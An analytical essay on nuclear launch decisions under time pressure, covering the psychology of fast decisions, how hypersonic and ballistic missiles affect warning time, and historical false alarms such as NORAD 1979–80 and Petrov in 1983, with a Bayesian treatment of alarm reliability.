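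A further difficulty for the critics is that submarines can wait to fire but still need someone to give the order. A very fast attack on a few command centres could leave the weapons intact but kill the people entitled to use them. Speed therefore matters even if the submarines survive, although the answer need not be a quick launch. Wright and Fetter suggest that in a crisis a government could plan its responses beforehand or move the president or his successors to aircraft or shelters likely to survive.

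On balance, the critics seem right about the United States, where most of the seven-minute problem would disappear if the country were willing to lose its silos. They are less obviously right about China, whose submarines are a weaker guarantee of retaliation. Britain can maintain its relaxed posture partly because it has a much larger nuclear ally. The defenders are right that law and procedure always leave a president free to wait, but whether he would feel free to do so with a general on the line and a deadline approaching is a psychological question.

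### Fast and slow thinking

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thought into System 1, which is quick, effortless and often guided by feeling, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The labels do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott stresses that System 1 works well most of the time, and that reacting quickly to predators helped our ancestors survive. But it fails in predictable ways when a problem requires weighing data, and time pressure pushes people to rely on it even for those problems.

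Quick judgment can be excellent in the right conditions. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied fire commanders and was much more impressed by intuition, set out where they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the situation has regular patterns and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders have often seen how burning buildings behave, but no president has ever seen how a nuclear attack unfolds, so any confidence he feels in his intuition about one doesn't come from practice.

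Kahneman's book includes experiments on priming, the idea that slight cues steer behaviour without people noticing. Several of these have fared badly when others repeated them, and in 2017 he admitted having put too much faith in small studies. The evidence on deadlines does not rest on those experiments. Kirchler and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, had more than 1,700 people in three countries choose between financial gambles. Some had to answer within seven seconds and others had to wait first. When the choices involved losses, the hurried group took more risks.

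A leader warned of an attack is also choosing among losses, but it is hard to say which choice is the gamble, because launching could start a war over a faulty sensor and waiting could mean losing the missiles. The experiment gives reason to expect worse, or at least different, decisions under a deadline, but no reason to expect launches in particular.

A president would probably decide with other people, and stress can impair groups too. The US Navy began a large research programme on teams under stress after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, seven minutes after take-off, killing 290 people. In one experiment from this line of research, *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* (1999), Driskell, Salas and Johnston found that people under stress attended more to their own task and less to the team, and that teams performed worse when this happened. In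 *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty trained team members to anticipate what their colleagues would need, so that they spent less time asking and answering questions. The trained teams performed better than a control group.

Training of that kind could plausibly help the officers who run a missile-warning conference, since they rehearse it often. It would help the president less, because someone else usually stands in for him at rehearsals. New technology may not help him much either. The roundtable's introduction, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis, but that many new systems also give people more data to absorb during one.

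### The Nuclear Biscuit

The closest thing to an experiment on the launch decision is The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg. It is named after the card that carries the president's codes, which is nicknamed the biscuit. A participant takes the oath of office as president and learns of an incoming nuclear strike. Advisers offer three ways to retaliate, and the participant has to choose before the attack destroys the American missiles in silos. The scenario allows about 15 minutes, with roughly seven for the decision, which is close to the figure in Wright and Fetter's timeline.

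Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021, according to the Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations with students at Princeton University and policy professionals in Washington. In *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), they deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can check how people explained what they did.

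According to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, two-thirds of participants launched, and people often escalated even after warnings that the alarm might be false. Kütt said of the early results in *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a *Guardian* article reposted by ISPR, that most people chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said in the same article that participants wished they knew more but felt "pressure to make a decision anyway". By her account, people also fell back on learned phrases and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. In a lecture reported by the Program on Science and Global Security (2025), she argued that emotion and intuition dominate such choices, and that decision-makers may form their preferences on the spot.

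Virtual danger can evidently produce real anxiety, even though nobody in a headset believes that millions of people are about to die. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* restaged a famous study in which an experimenter tells people to give electric shocks to a learner who makes mistakes. The participants knew that the learner was a computer-generated figure, but skin and heart measurements still showed stress, which was greater in those who could see and hear her. Two participants emphasized the right answers as they read them out, trying to help her. A simulation can't reproduce a president's experience or responsibility, and students and policy staff may differ from presidents in either direction.

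The proportion who launched does not by itself show that time pressure made them do it, because people also approve nuclear strikes without it. In a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56 per cent of respondents approved a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops, and about 48 per cent did so when the toll was two million. That scenario involved no deadline and no missiles heading for the United States. The questions are too different for the percentages to be compared directly.

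The way advisers present the options may affect a president's decision as much as the shortage of time. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and their collaborators found that when they offered both a smaller and a larger strike alongside the choice not to strike, more people picked the smaller one, which looked moderate by comparison. Some who had refused to strike when there was only one nuclear option changed their minds. In a survey experiment, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the menu of strikes also stated that they could decline. Those who switched would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. They had apparently wanted a way out but had not thought to ask for one, and defenders of launch on warning are relying on a president to think of it in seven minutes.

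## Hypersonic missiles and warning time

Tracy and Wright (2021) pointed out in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* that a hypersonic missile could reach the United States within 15 minutes only if Russia fired it from much closer, and that a ballistic missile fired from there would be just as quick. In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command had told a Senate committee that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, and that a hypersonic one could take half as long or less. On the American timetable, which already gives the president only seven minutes to decide, an attack that landed after 15 minutes would leave no time to deliberate.

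Hypersonic missiles could still reduce some countries' warning time by several minutes. Their speed matters less than their low flight, which hides them from radar, and their ability to turn, which makes it hard to tell where they are going.

### What counts as hypersonic

"Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. An intercontinental ballistic missile exceeds Mach 20, and any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres reaches Mach 5. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, therefore call the term ambiguous. Most people use it for missiles that spend much of their flight in the atmosphere and depend on lift to stay up, but it can refer to any of these:

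- Hypersonic glide vehicle: a rocket accelerates it, and it then glides without power through the upper atmosphere, turning if necessary. Russia's Avangard reportedly reaches Mach 20 or more, and the glider on China's DF-17 reaches Mach 5 to 10.
- Hypersonic cruise missile: a rocket brings it up to speed, and an air-breathing engine then keeps it there. The fuels in current military designs limit it to below about Mach 10. Russia's Tsirkon is an example.
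- Manoeuvring ballistic warhead: it follows the usual arc through space and steers only after it re-enters the atmosphere.

Specialists disagree about how to classify some missiles. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, a 2026 contribution to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, lists Russia's air-launched Kinzhal as a hypersonic glide missile but notes that others call it "aeroballistic". Tracy and Wright's 2023 paper described it as a ballistic missile that steers with fins during re-entry. These labels matter little for warning time, which depends on a missile's path, its launch point and the sensors used to detect it.

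### What drag does to a glider

Tracy and Wright simulated a glider and a ballistic missile on the same rocket, the Minotaur IV, so that any difference in flight time would come from the path. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. It has a mass of 1,000 kg and generates 2.6 times as much lift as drag. At each step, the model calculates speed, direction, position and altitude from gravity, lift, drag and the centrifugal effect of flying around a curved Earth.

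A glider in level flight loses speed at a rate of roughly

(g − v²/r) / (L/D)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v the speed, r the distance from the Earth's centre and L/D the lift-to-drag ratio. At 6 km per second, the centrifugal effect supports more than half the glider's weight. The wings need to support only the rest, and drag takes away about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km per second the wings must support most of the weight, so the glider loses speed twice as fast. By this formula, a glider that starts at 6 km per second slows to half that speed after about 5,800 km. Tracy and Wright's fuller model gives 6,000 km.

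A ballistic warhead avoids nearly all of this drag because it coasts through space, but it usually takes a longer route. The most fuel-efficient path to a target 8,100 km away rises more than 1,000 km above the Earth. On a depressed trajectory, the rocket turns towards the target earlier and the warhead flies a lower, shorter path.

The simulated glider takes about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States, compared with about 30 for a ballistic missile on the usual path. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrives slightly sooner than the glider, even when carrying the same 1,000 kg. A modern nuclear warhead and its re-entry vehicle may weigh half that, and with this lighter load the ballistic missile covers 8,500 km in about 21 minutes.

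Tracy and Wright call the glider's advantage over the usual ballistic path modest. The five minutes it saves are a small share of the flight, but losing them would cut a seven-minute deliberation to two if the other steps took as long as before. Whether gliders shorten the decision window depends on what the attacker would have fired instead. A Russian government willing to accept less range or payload could have saved those minutes without developing a glider, by firing ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories.

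### Can satellites see a glider?

A hypersonic weapon that flew no faster than a ballistic missile could still shorten warning time if it escaped detection. Infrared satellites can detect the launch of a long-range glider, because it uses the same kind of large rocket as an intercontinental ballistic missile. The glider remains visible after that because friction and compression of the air heat much of its surface to well over 1,000 °C, while a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below room temperature.

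Tracy and Wright compared the glider's infrared brightness with the faintest source that American satellites could reliably detect. For the older Defense Support Program satellites, they used a threshold of 20 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power emitted in a given direction. A glider that starts at 6 km per second stays above that threshold for 19 minutes, which covers about three-quarters of its maximum glide range. For the newer Space-Based Infrared System, which had fewer published details, they assumed a threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian. The glider exceeds that for almost its entire glide.

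These calculations assume that the satellite is directly overhead. The older satellites orbit above the equator, so a glider near one of the poles could appear dimmer by up to about half, and the satellites might lose track of it for a while. This gap is serious because the shortest routes between Russia and the United States pass over the Arctic. The newer system reduces the gap with satellites on elongated orbits that look down on high latitudes.

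In 2020 the Pentagon's research chief said that hypersonic missiles were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets American satellites could track. Tracy and Wright reply that this compares a glider with a rocket's exhaust plume, which can exceed 1,000 kilowatts per steradian. They argue that the glider should be compared with the faintest source the satellites can detect. Their objection seems right, though only the Pentagon knows exactly how well its newer satellites perform.

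### The Pentagon's reply

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) recommended that the United States slow its development and purchase of these weapons. Tracy worked for the organisation, which campaigns for arms control. Michael White, then the Pentagon's hypersonics director, also had a stake. He answered the study in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step*.

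White accepted the calculated flight times over intercontinental distances but said they were "not the relevant metric". The United States was developing only non-nuclear hypersonic missiles for regional wars. In those wars, the missiles would supplement bombers and subsonic cruise missiles, and could cut a flight of two hours or more to between 10 and 20 minutes. An enemy can move a mobile launcher or a command post in two hours but probably not in ten minutes.

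He also distinguished detecting a glider from tracking it well enough to shoot it down. After a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity is almost the only force acting on it, so computers can predict where it will land. A glider may turn, or fly around the area a radar is searching. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, agreed that detection by infrared satellites was "not really in contention" and said gliders' advantage was that they are hard to intercept.

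Other critics said that the HTV-2, which never completed a full flight test, was a poor guide to newer designs. Tracy replied that he had seen no evidence that the newer designs were much better. In their 2023 paper, he and Wright supported this reply by noting that the US Army and Navy had chosen a cone-shaped glider with an estimated lift-to-drag ratio of about 2.2, so the earlier model probably overstated that glider's performance. They also found that turning in mid-flight can greatly reduce a glider's speed and range, and that a manoeuvring ballistic warhead could often do the same job. They cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that gliders could cost a third more than such warheads.

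White and his critics disagree less about warning than they seem to. He concedes that gliders aren't importantly faster between continents, and Tracy and Wright concede that gliders can fly beneath defences built to hit warheads in space. A missile that is better at evading interceptors doesn't necessarily leave a president less time to decide.

White's regional comparison also leaves out how low cruise missiles fly. A slow cruise missile may take two hours to arrive, but because it flies close to the ground, radar may still give less warning of it than of a glider.

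### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides distant, low-flying objects. An object at altitude h clears the horizon at a ground distance of R × arccos(R / (R + h)), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The following figures are illustrative and assume a radar beside the target.

| Object | Altitude | Distance when it clears the horizon | Speed over the ground | Time to arrival |
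|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 3,350 km | 5.5 km/s | 10 minutes |
| Long-range glider | 40 km | 710 km | 4 km/s | 3 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 50 metres | 25 km | 0.25 km/s | Under 2 minutes |

A country that relies on this radar therefore gets about seven minutes less warning of the glider than of the ballistic warhead, even though the glider flies more slowly. The cruise missile flies at a sixteenth of the glider's speed and gives the least warning. The formula's distances are approximate. Satellite Observation's *Detecting hypersonics* (2018) gives a maximum of 700 km for a vehicle at an altitude of 30 km, where the formula gives about 620 km, possibly because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. Radars placed well forward can detect a missile much earlier if it passes near them.

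James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, reached similar conclusions by studying how American gliders would affect other countries. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton 2015) used data from the HTV-2 tests to build a simple model of a glider's path and calculate how much warning its target would have. It also derived the lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 that Tracy and Wright later adopted. In an earlier policy paper, Acton (2013) judged that advanced warning satellites could give useful warning of most and perhaps all such weapons, while ground radars would generally be ineffective against gliders. The three minutes in the table are consistent with that judgment.

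### Who would lose warning time

A country with good infrared satellites would detect the launch of an intercontinental glider as early as that of a ballistic missile. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to shorten the country's response time meaningfully. Their conclusion is convincing for the first alert but less so for confirmation. Under the American two-sensor rule, a launch on warning has to wait for radar, which would normally confirm an attack at minute 10. A glider with a 25-minute flight might not appear on radar until about minute 22 if no forward radar lay near its path, and that would be too late to launch the silo missiles.

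This problem would matter most in a small attack. An enemy trying to destroy some 400 missile silos would need hundreds of warheads. Russia has only about a dozen Avangards, so the rest would have to be ballistic warheads, which radars would detect at the usual time. A few gliders could threaten Washington and the main command centres, as Wright and Fetter feared a few orbital weapons might. But the satellites would report the launch more than 20 minutes before impact, probably enough time to move the president.

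A country without working early-warning satellites would lose much more warning time. If an enemy had fired long-range gliders at Russia in 2015, when it had none working, Russia's leaders might have had about three minutes between the first radar contact and impact, too little time to assess the warning and send an order.

How much gliders shorten warning in a regional war depends heavily on distance. A country with radar but no satellites would detect a ballistic missile fired from 2,000 km away roughly nine minutes before impact, if the missile took the usual path and rose to about 460 km. It would detect a glider travelling at Mach 10 and an altitude of 38 km about four minutes before impact. But New Delhi and Islamabad are only 690 km apart, so a glider at that altitude would be above the radar horizon for practically the whole flight and would shorten the few minutes of warning only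 slightly.

Ordinary ballistic missiles can also shorten warning time, without flying any faster, if they are based closer to their targets. In December 2025 Russia announced that the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, had entered service in Belarus. By the rough formula for flight time, a missile launched from eastern Belarus would reach Berlin, about 1,200 km away, in about nine minutes. One launched from the Russian test range used for the Oreshnik's first combat launch would take about 12 minutes.

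### Uncertainty about targets and warheads

A government that detects a missile must also judge what it will hit and what it carries. Acton distinguishes several ways this can go wrong. "Destination ambiguity" means that a country can't tell whether it is the one under attack. For example, an American glider aimed at a North Korean missile base might seem to be heading for China during much of its flight. "Warhead ambiguity" means that a country can't tell whether the weapon is nuclear. Acton warns that the danger is greatest when the two occur together.

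Satellites reduce the first problem but don't remove it. According to Tracy and Wright, when a slowing glider becomes too dim for a modern satellite to detect, it can still travel about 400 km forwards and 200 km to either side. It could land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Earlier in the flight, the possible area is much larger. Officials could therefore learn of a launch within a minute but still not know ten minutes later whether the missile was heading for a capital, a missile field or another country.

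Uncertainty about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead predates hypersonic gliders. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles. Members of Congress worried that Russia might mistake one for a nuclear missile and retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon later dropped the plan. The Obama administration argued that gliders would avoid the problem because their path would distinguish them from nuclear ballistic missiles. Acton objected that radars would lose track of the glider after launch, so an observer could neither follow nor predict its path.

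Tracy and Wright's findings weaken Acton's objection for countries whose satellites can follow the glider's heat. But the administration's argument has had another problem since 2019, because Russia put the nuclear-armed Avangard into service that year and a gliding path no longer implies a conventional warhead. An observer would have to know which country had launched the missile and believe what that country said about its arsenal.

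Even a correctly identified conventional missile could cause inadvertent escalation if it hit something that also serves nuclear forces, a problem Acton calls "target ambiguity". China reportedly uses one command system for its nuclear missiles and its conventional anti-ship missiles, so an American attack on that system to protect aircraft carriers could look to Beijing like an attempt to disable its control of its nuclear weapons. Faster conventional missiles would leave less time to work out the purpose of an attack, but slow ones could cause the same confusion.

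### The record in Ukraine

Before Russia used its new missiles in battle, they had a fearsome reputation. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, said there was no defence against hypersonic weapons. Tracy's 2026 article compares such expectations with what happened in Ukraine.

| Missile | First use in Ukraine | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal | March 2022 | Ukraine reportedly intercepted about a quarter of those it tried to stop |
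| Tsirkon | February 2024 | Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik | November 2024 | Reports described limited damage at a factory in Dnipro |

Ukraine shot down its first Kinzhal on 4 May 2023 and six more on 16 May, using American Patriot defences. Some of the interceptors were of a type that entered service in the late 1990s. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said that Tsirkons become vulnerable because they slow as they dive through the dense lower air. Tracy and Wright had modelled the same effect of drag for gliders.

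Most of the missiles still got through, and Tracy concludes only that they turned out to be ordinary weapons. His comparison with Russian glide bombs, which are old bombs fitted with cheap kits, supports this. Analysts had largely ignored glide bombs, but Ukraine has found them very hard to stop, and some commentators consider them harder to hit than Kinzhals. The bombs are slow, but they are small, have no engine and arrive in large numbers.

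The record is weaker evidence about nuclear warning than about interception, because none of the three missiles is an intercontinental glider. The Oreshnik is a ballistic missile, although Putin calls it hypersonic, and the Kinzhal's status is disputed. Ukrainians also often get warning of a possible Kinzhal attack before any launch, because air-raid alarms sound when the aircraft that carry the missile take off.

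The war has provided a limited test of warhead ambiguity. All three missiles can carry nuclear warheads, but no government has responded as if one was carrying them. After the Oreshnik struck Dnipro, Ukrainian officials at first said that Russia had fired an intercontinental missile, a type that countries deploy only with nuclear warheads. But Russia had notified the United States shortly before the launch, through a channel meant for reducing nuclear risks, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed rivals at war with each other might not send or believe such a notice. Tracy describes the Dnipro strike as the Oreshnik's only use, but Russia fired another at the Lviv region in January 2026.

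### Can exaggerated fears shorten the window?

Leaders act on what they believe a weapon can do, so a false belief about hypersonic missiles could be dangerous even if the missiles were not. A government that wrongly expected hypersonic gliders to arrive without warning might adopt a nuclear posture that gave its own leaders less time to decide how to respond.

Tracy and Wright argue that such beliefs can spread when officials control both the expertise and the message. The Pentagon, they write, had a near-monopoly on expertise in hypersonic flight and an interest in describing the weapons in ways that would persuade Congress to fund them. When the head of Strategic Command compared a hypersonic missile launched nearby with a ballistic missile launched from Russia, the press and analysts repeated the implication that the new weapon could halve the flight time. This account fits the public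 statements they cite, although officials may also have believed what they said.

There is much less evidence that these beliefs have made any country's nuclear posture hastier. China's movement towards launch on warning seems to come mainly from fear of American counterforce and missile defences, neither of which requires gliders. The United States responded to the exaggerated fear that gliders are invisible partly by developing new tracking satellites, which will give American leaders better warning if they work. It launched two prototypes in February 2024.

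Tracy suggests that using a weapon in war can reduce the danger. If it performs less impressively than people expected, its owner should become less overconfident and its opponents less anxious, making both less likely to escalate. He shows that Western officials and analysts talked differently about Russia's missiles after seeing them used, but not that any government changed its alert level or war plans as a result. The weapon's owner may also learn more slowly than its opponents. In December 2024, a month after the Oreshnik's unimpressive first use, Putin said that Western defences had no chance of stopping it and proposed a "duel" over Kyiv to prove it.

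More countries are now deploying or displaying hypersonic weapons. China paraded new hypersonic anti-ship missiles in September 2025, and the US Army took its first long-range hypersonic missile system, Dark Eagle, to an exercise in Australia that summer. Dark Eagle carries a conventional warhead and has a range of at least 2,775 km. Governments may eventually learn from combat how well missiles like these perform. They cannot safely learn this way about nuclear-armed gliders such as the Avangard, so any exaggerated beliefs about those gliders will be harder to correct.

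## False alarms, misperception and miscalculation

A misperception is a false belief about what an opponent is doing, can do or intends, such as an exaggerated belief about its missiles. In the 1970s, American officials interpreted new Soviet missiles as a sign that Moscow wanted to be able to win by striking first. Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces.

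A false alarm is a report of an attack that isn't happening. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported missiles. Officers soon realised the mistake, so the false alarm did not lead to a misperception.

Miscalculation is a deliberate choice that goes wrong because the person making it misjudged its consequences. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, expecting President John Kennedy to accept them once they were in place. Kennedy blockaded the island instead.

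The same crisis nearly escalated inadvertently. American warships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer dissuaded him. Katzenstein (2025) emphasises in *The Missiles of 1962* how widely the power to act was spread across the many layers of both militaries.

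Other writers define these terms differently. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett calls a nuclear war "inadvertent" if it begins when a country mistakes an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack, so his term includes wars that start from false alarms. The narrower terms are useful because different errors have different remedies. Better radar might have prevented the alarm in Greenland, but it would not have changed Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy.

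### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning system, which automatically alerted command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979), a military aide at the White House, forwarded an explanation of the false alarm that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for President Jimmy Carter. According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw within a minute that something was wrong. They received some sensor data directly, and the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no attack. An emergency conference dismissed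 the warning in less than six minutes. Nobody put nuclear forces on higher alert, but ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard.

Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden the computer's mistake. The documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) are less reassuring. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was refused for lack of money. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, told his superiors that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them.

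According to one story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told of this attack by telephone at three in the morning and was a minute from waking the president. Later researchers have doubted the story, partly because the alarm seems to have come during the working day. Colonel Odom received a better-documented call about a supposed missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the "four or five minutes" that were left.

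The next serious failure took much longer to clear up. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The records conflict in places, so some of the times given for the early morning of 3 June are approximate.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it shows 200 |
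| 2.27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2.29 | SAC's crews apparently shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2.31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2.39 | A Pentagon duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
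| 2.40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2.49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference, one level below the one that includes the president |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 2.57 | The conference ends |

NORAD's computer constantly sent the other centres test messages, normally showing zero missiles, to check that the lines worked. A faulty 46-cent chip seems to have replaced some of the zeros with twos. The test messages were meant to reveal faults but had created a new way for the system to fail, much as Perrow's theory of accidents would predict.

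NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and on 6 June false missiles appeared again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) described the data as "almost identical" to the data from three days earlier. NORAD gave its formal "no" in about three and a half minutes, but SAC's crews had again started their engines, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. Brown later wrote to Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

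Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate. In *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, they accepted SAC's decision to send crews to their aircraft and explained the higher-level conference of 3 June as a way to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous", since every command post already believed the data were wrong. He thinks the operators followed their checklists because no checklist had a step for distrusting what the screen showed.

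His criticism seems fair. On 3 June NORAD found in about three minutes that there was no attack, but the command centres kept acting for another half an hour as though there might be one.

In its 1981 report *NORAD’s Missile Warning System*, the GAO, Congress's auditor, looked beyond the chip and blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the known causes of false reports but that false reports were still occurring.

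### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had been in service for nine months reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellites watched American missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of their infrared sensors. That night, close to the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

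The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite's visual image showed no launch. Petrov also doubted that the United States would attack without warning or with so few missiles, and he knew the new system was unreliable. He later said that he took about five minutes to decide the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

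According to Podvig, the alarm probably went up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's report that it was false followed it. Three higher command centres could have questioned the warning. The Arms Control Association instead repeats the familiar story that Petrov defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, and the William J. Perry Project says a launch would have been likely without him.

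Soviet procedure was also slower than the American one. Leaders who believed a warning would first have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not launch any missiles. They then expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig concludes that people have somewhat exaggerated the danger. He relies largely on memoirs and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents on such accidents are available. Still, those who think a launch was likely have not explained how a false alarm would have led to one despite these steps.

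On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere, and it rose to about 1,500 km in view of a Russian warning radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk with his commanders. Podvig doubts this, and no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it. Some evidence suggests that aides showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked only after the event. Even if he did use it, no account suggests that he issued the preliminary command.

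### A missile that nobody meant to fire

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's air force tracked it from 6.43 to 6.50 pm. By Pakistan's account, the missile flew over India, then turned, crossed the border and crashed near Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan. It killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

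Pakistan's radar correctly showed a missile coming from India, so this was not a false alarm. The danger was misperception, because the radar couldn't show whether the launch was intentional or what the missile carried. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed amiss.

Seven minutes was too short to establish what had happened, and India did not promptly explain. Pakistan could safely wait because one missile could not disarm it and no others followed. If the same accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, when India was attacking Pakistani air bases, it would have looked like part of the attack.

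### How a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how much the setting matters. It combines the probability of an attack before the alarm (the prior) with the reliability of the sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

0.99 × prior / (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))

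On a calm day, when the prior probability of an attack might be one in a million, the probability that a warning is real is about 0.1 per cent. If a crisis raises the prior to one in 1,000, that probability rises to about 50 per cent, even though the equipment and the signal are the same.

A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, changes the figures again.

| | Calm day | Crisis |
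|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack before any alarm | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| After one sensor gives an alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| If the second sensor also gives an alarm | 50% | 99.9% |
| If the second sensor is working and detects nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

In the earlier illustration of striking first, a government did better to strike once the probability of an attack passed 40 per cent. A single alarm in the crisis would raise that probability to 50 per cent, but waiting a few more minutes for the second sensor could reduce it to 1 per cent.

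A second sensor helps confirm a warning only if it is independent of the first. In June 1980, screens at several command centres showed missiles, but the false numbers all came from one computer at NORAD, so the matching displays did not confirm an attack. The useful evidence was that satellites and radars had detected no launches.

American procedures apparently took into account how likely an attack already seemed, which could be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning. According to Blair, NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the likelihood of attack, and any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce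 high confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack.

Bayes' rule supports taking a crisis into account when judging whether a warning of attack is real. But the prior, or how likely an attack seemed before the warning, is someone's judgment of an opponent, so a misperception can make a false alarm convincing. A leader's biases can have the same effect.

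### Can the check finish in time?

An officer may be able to disprove an alarm and still run out of time. Researchers have modelled this as a race between the check and the decision window. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of t minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved after T minutes is

exp(−T/t)

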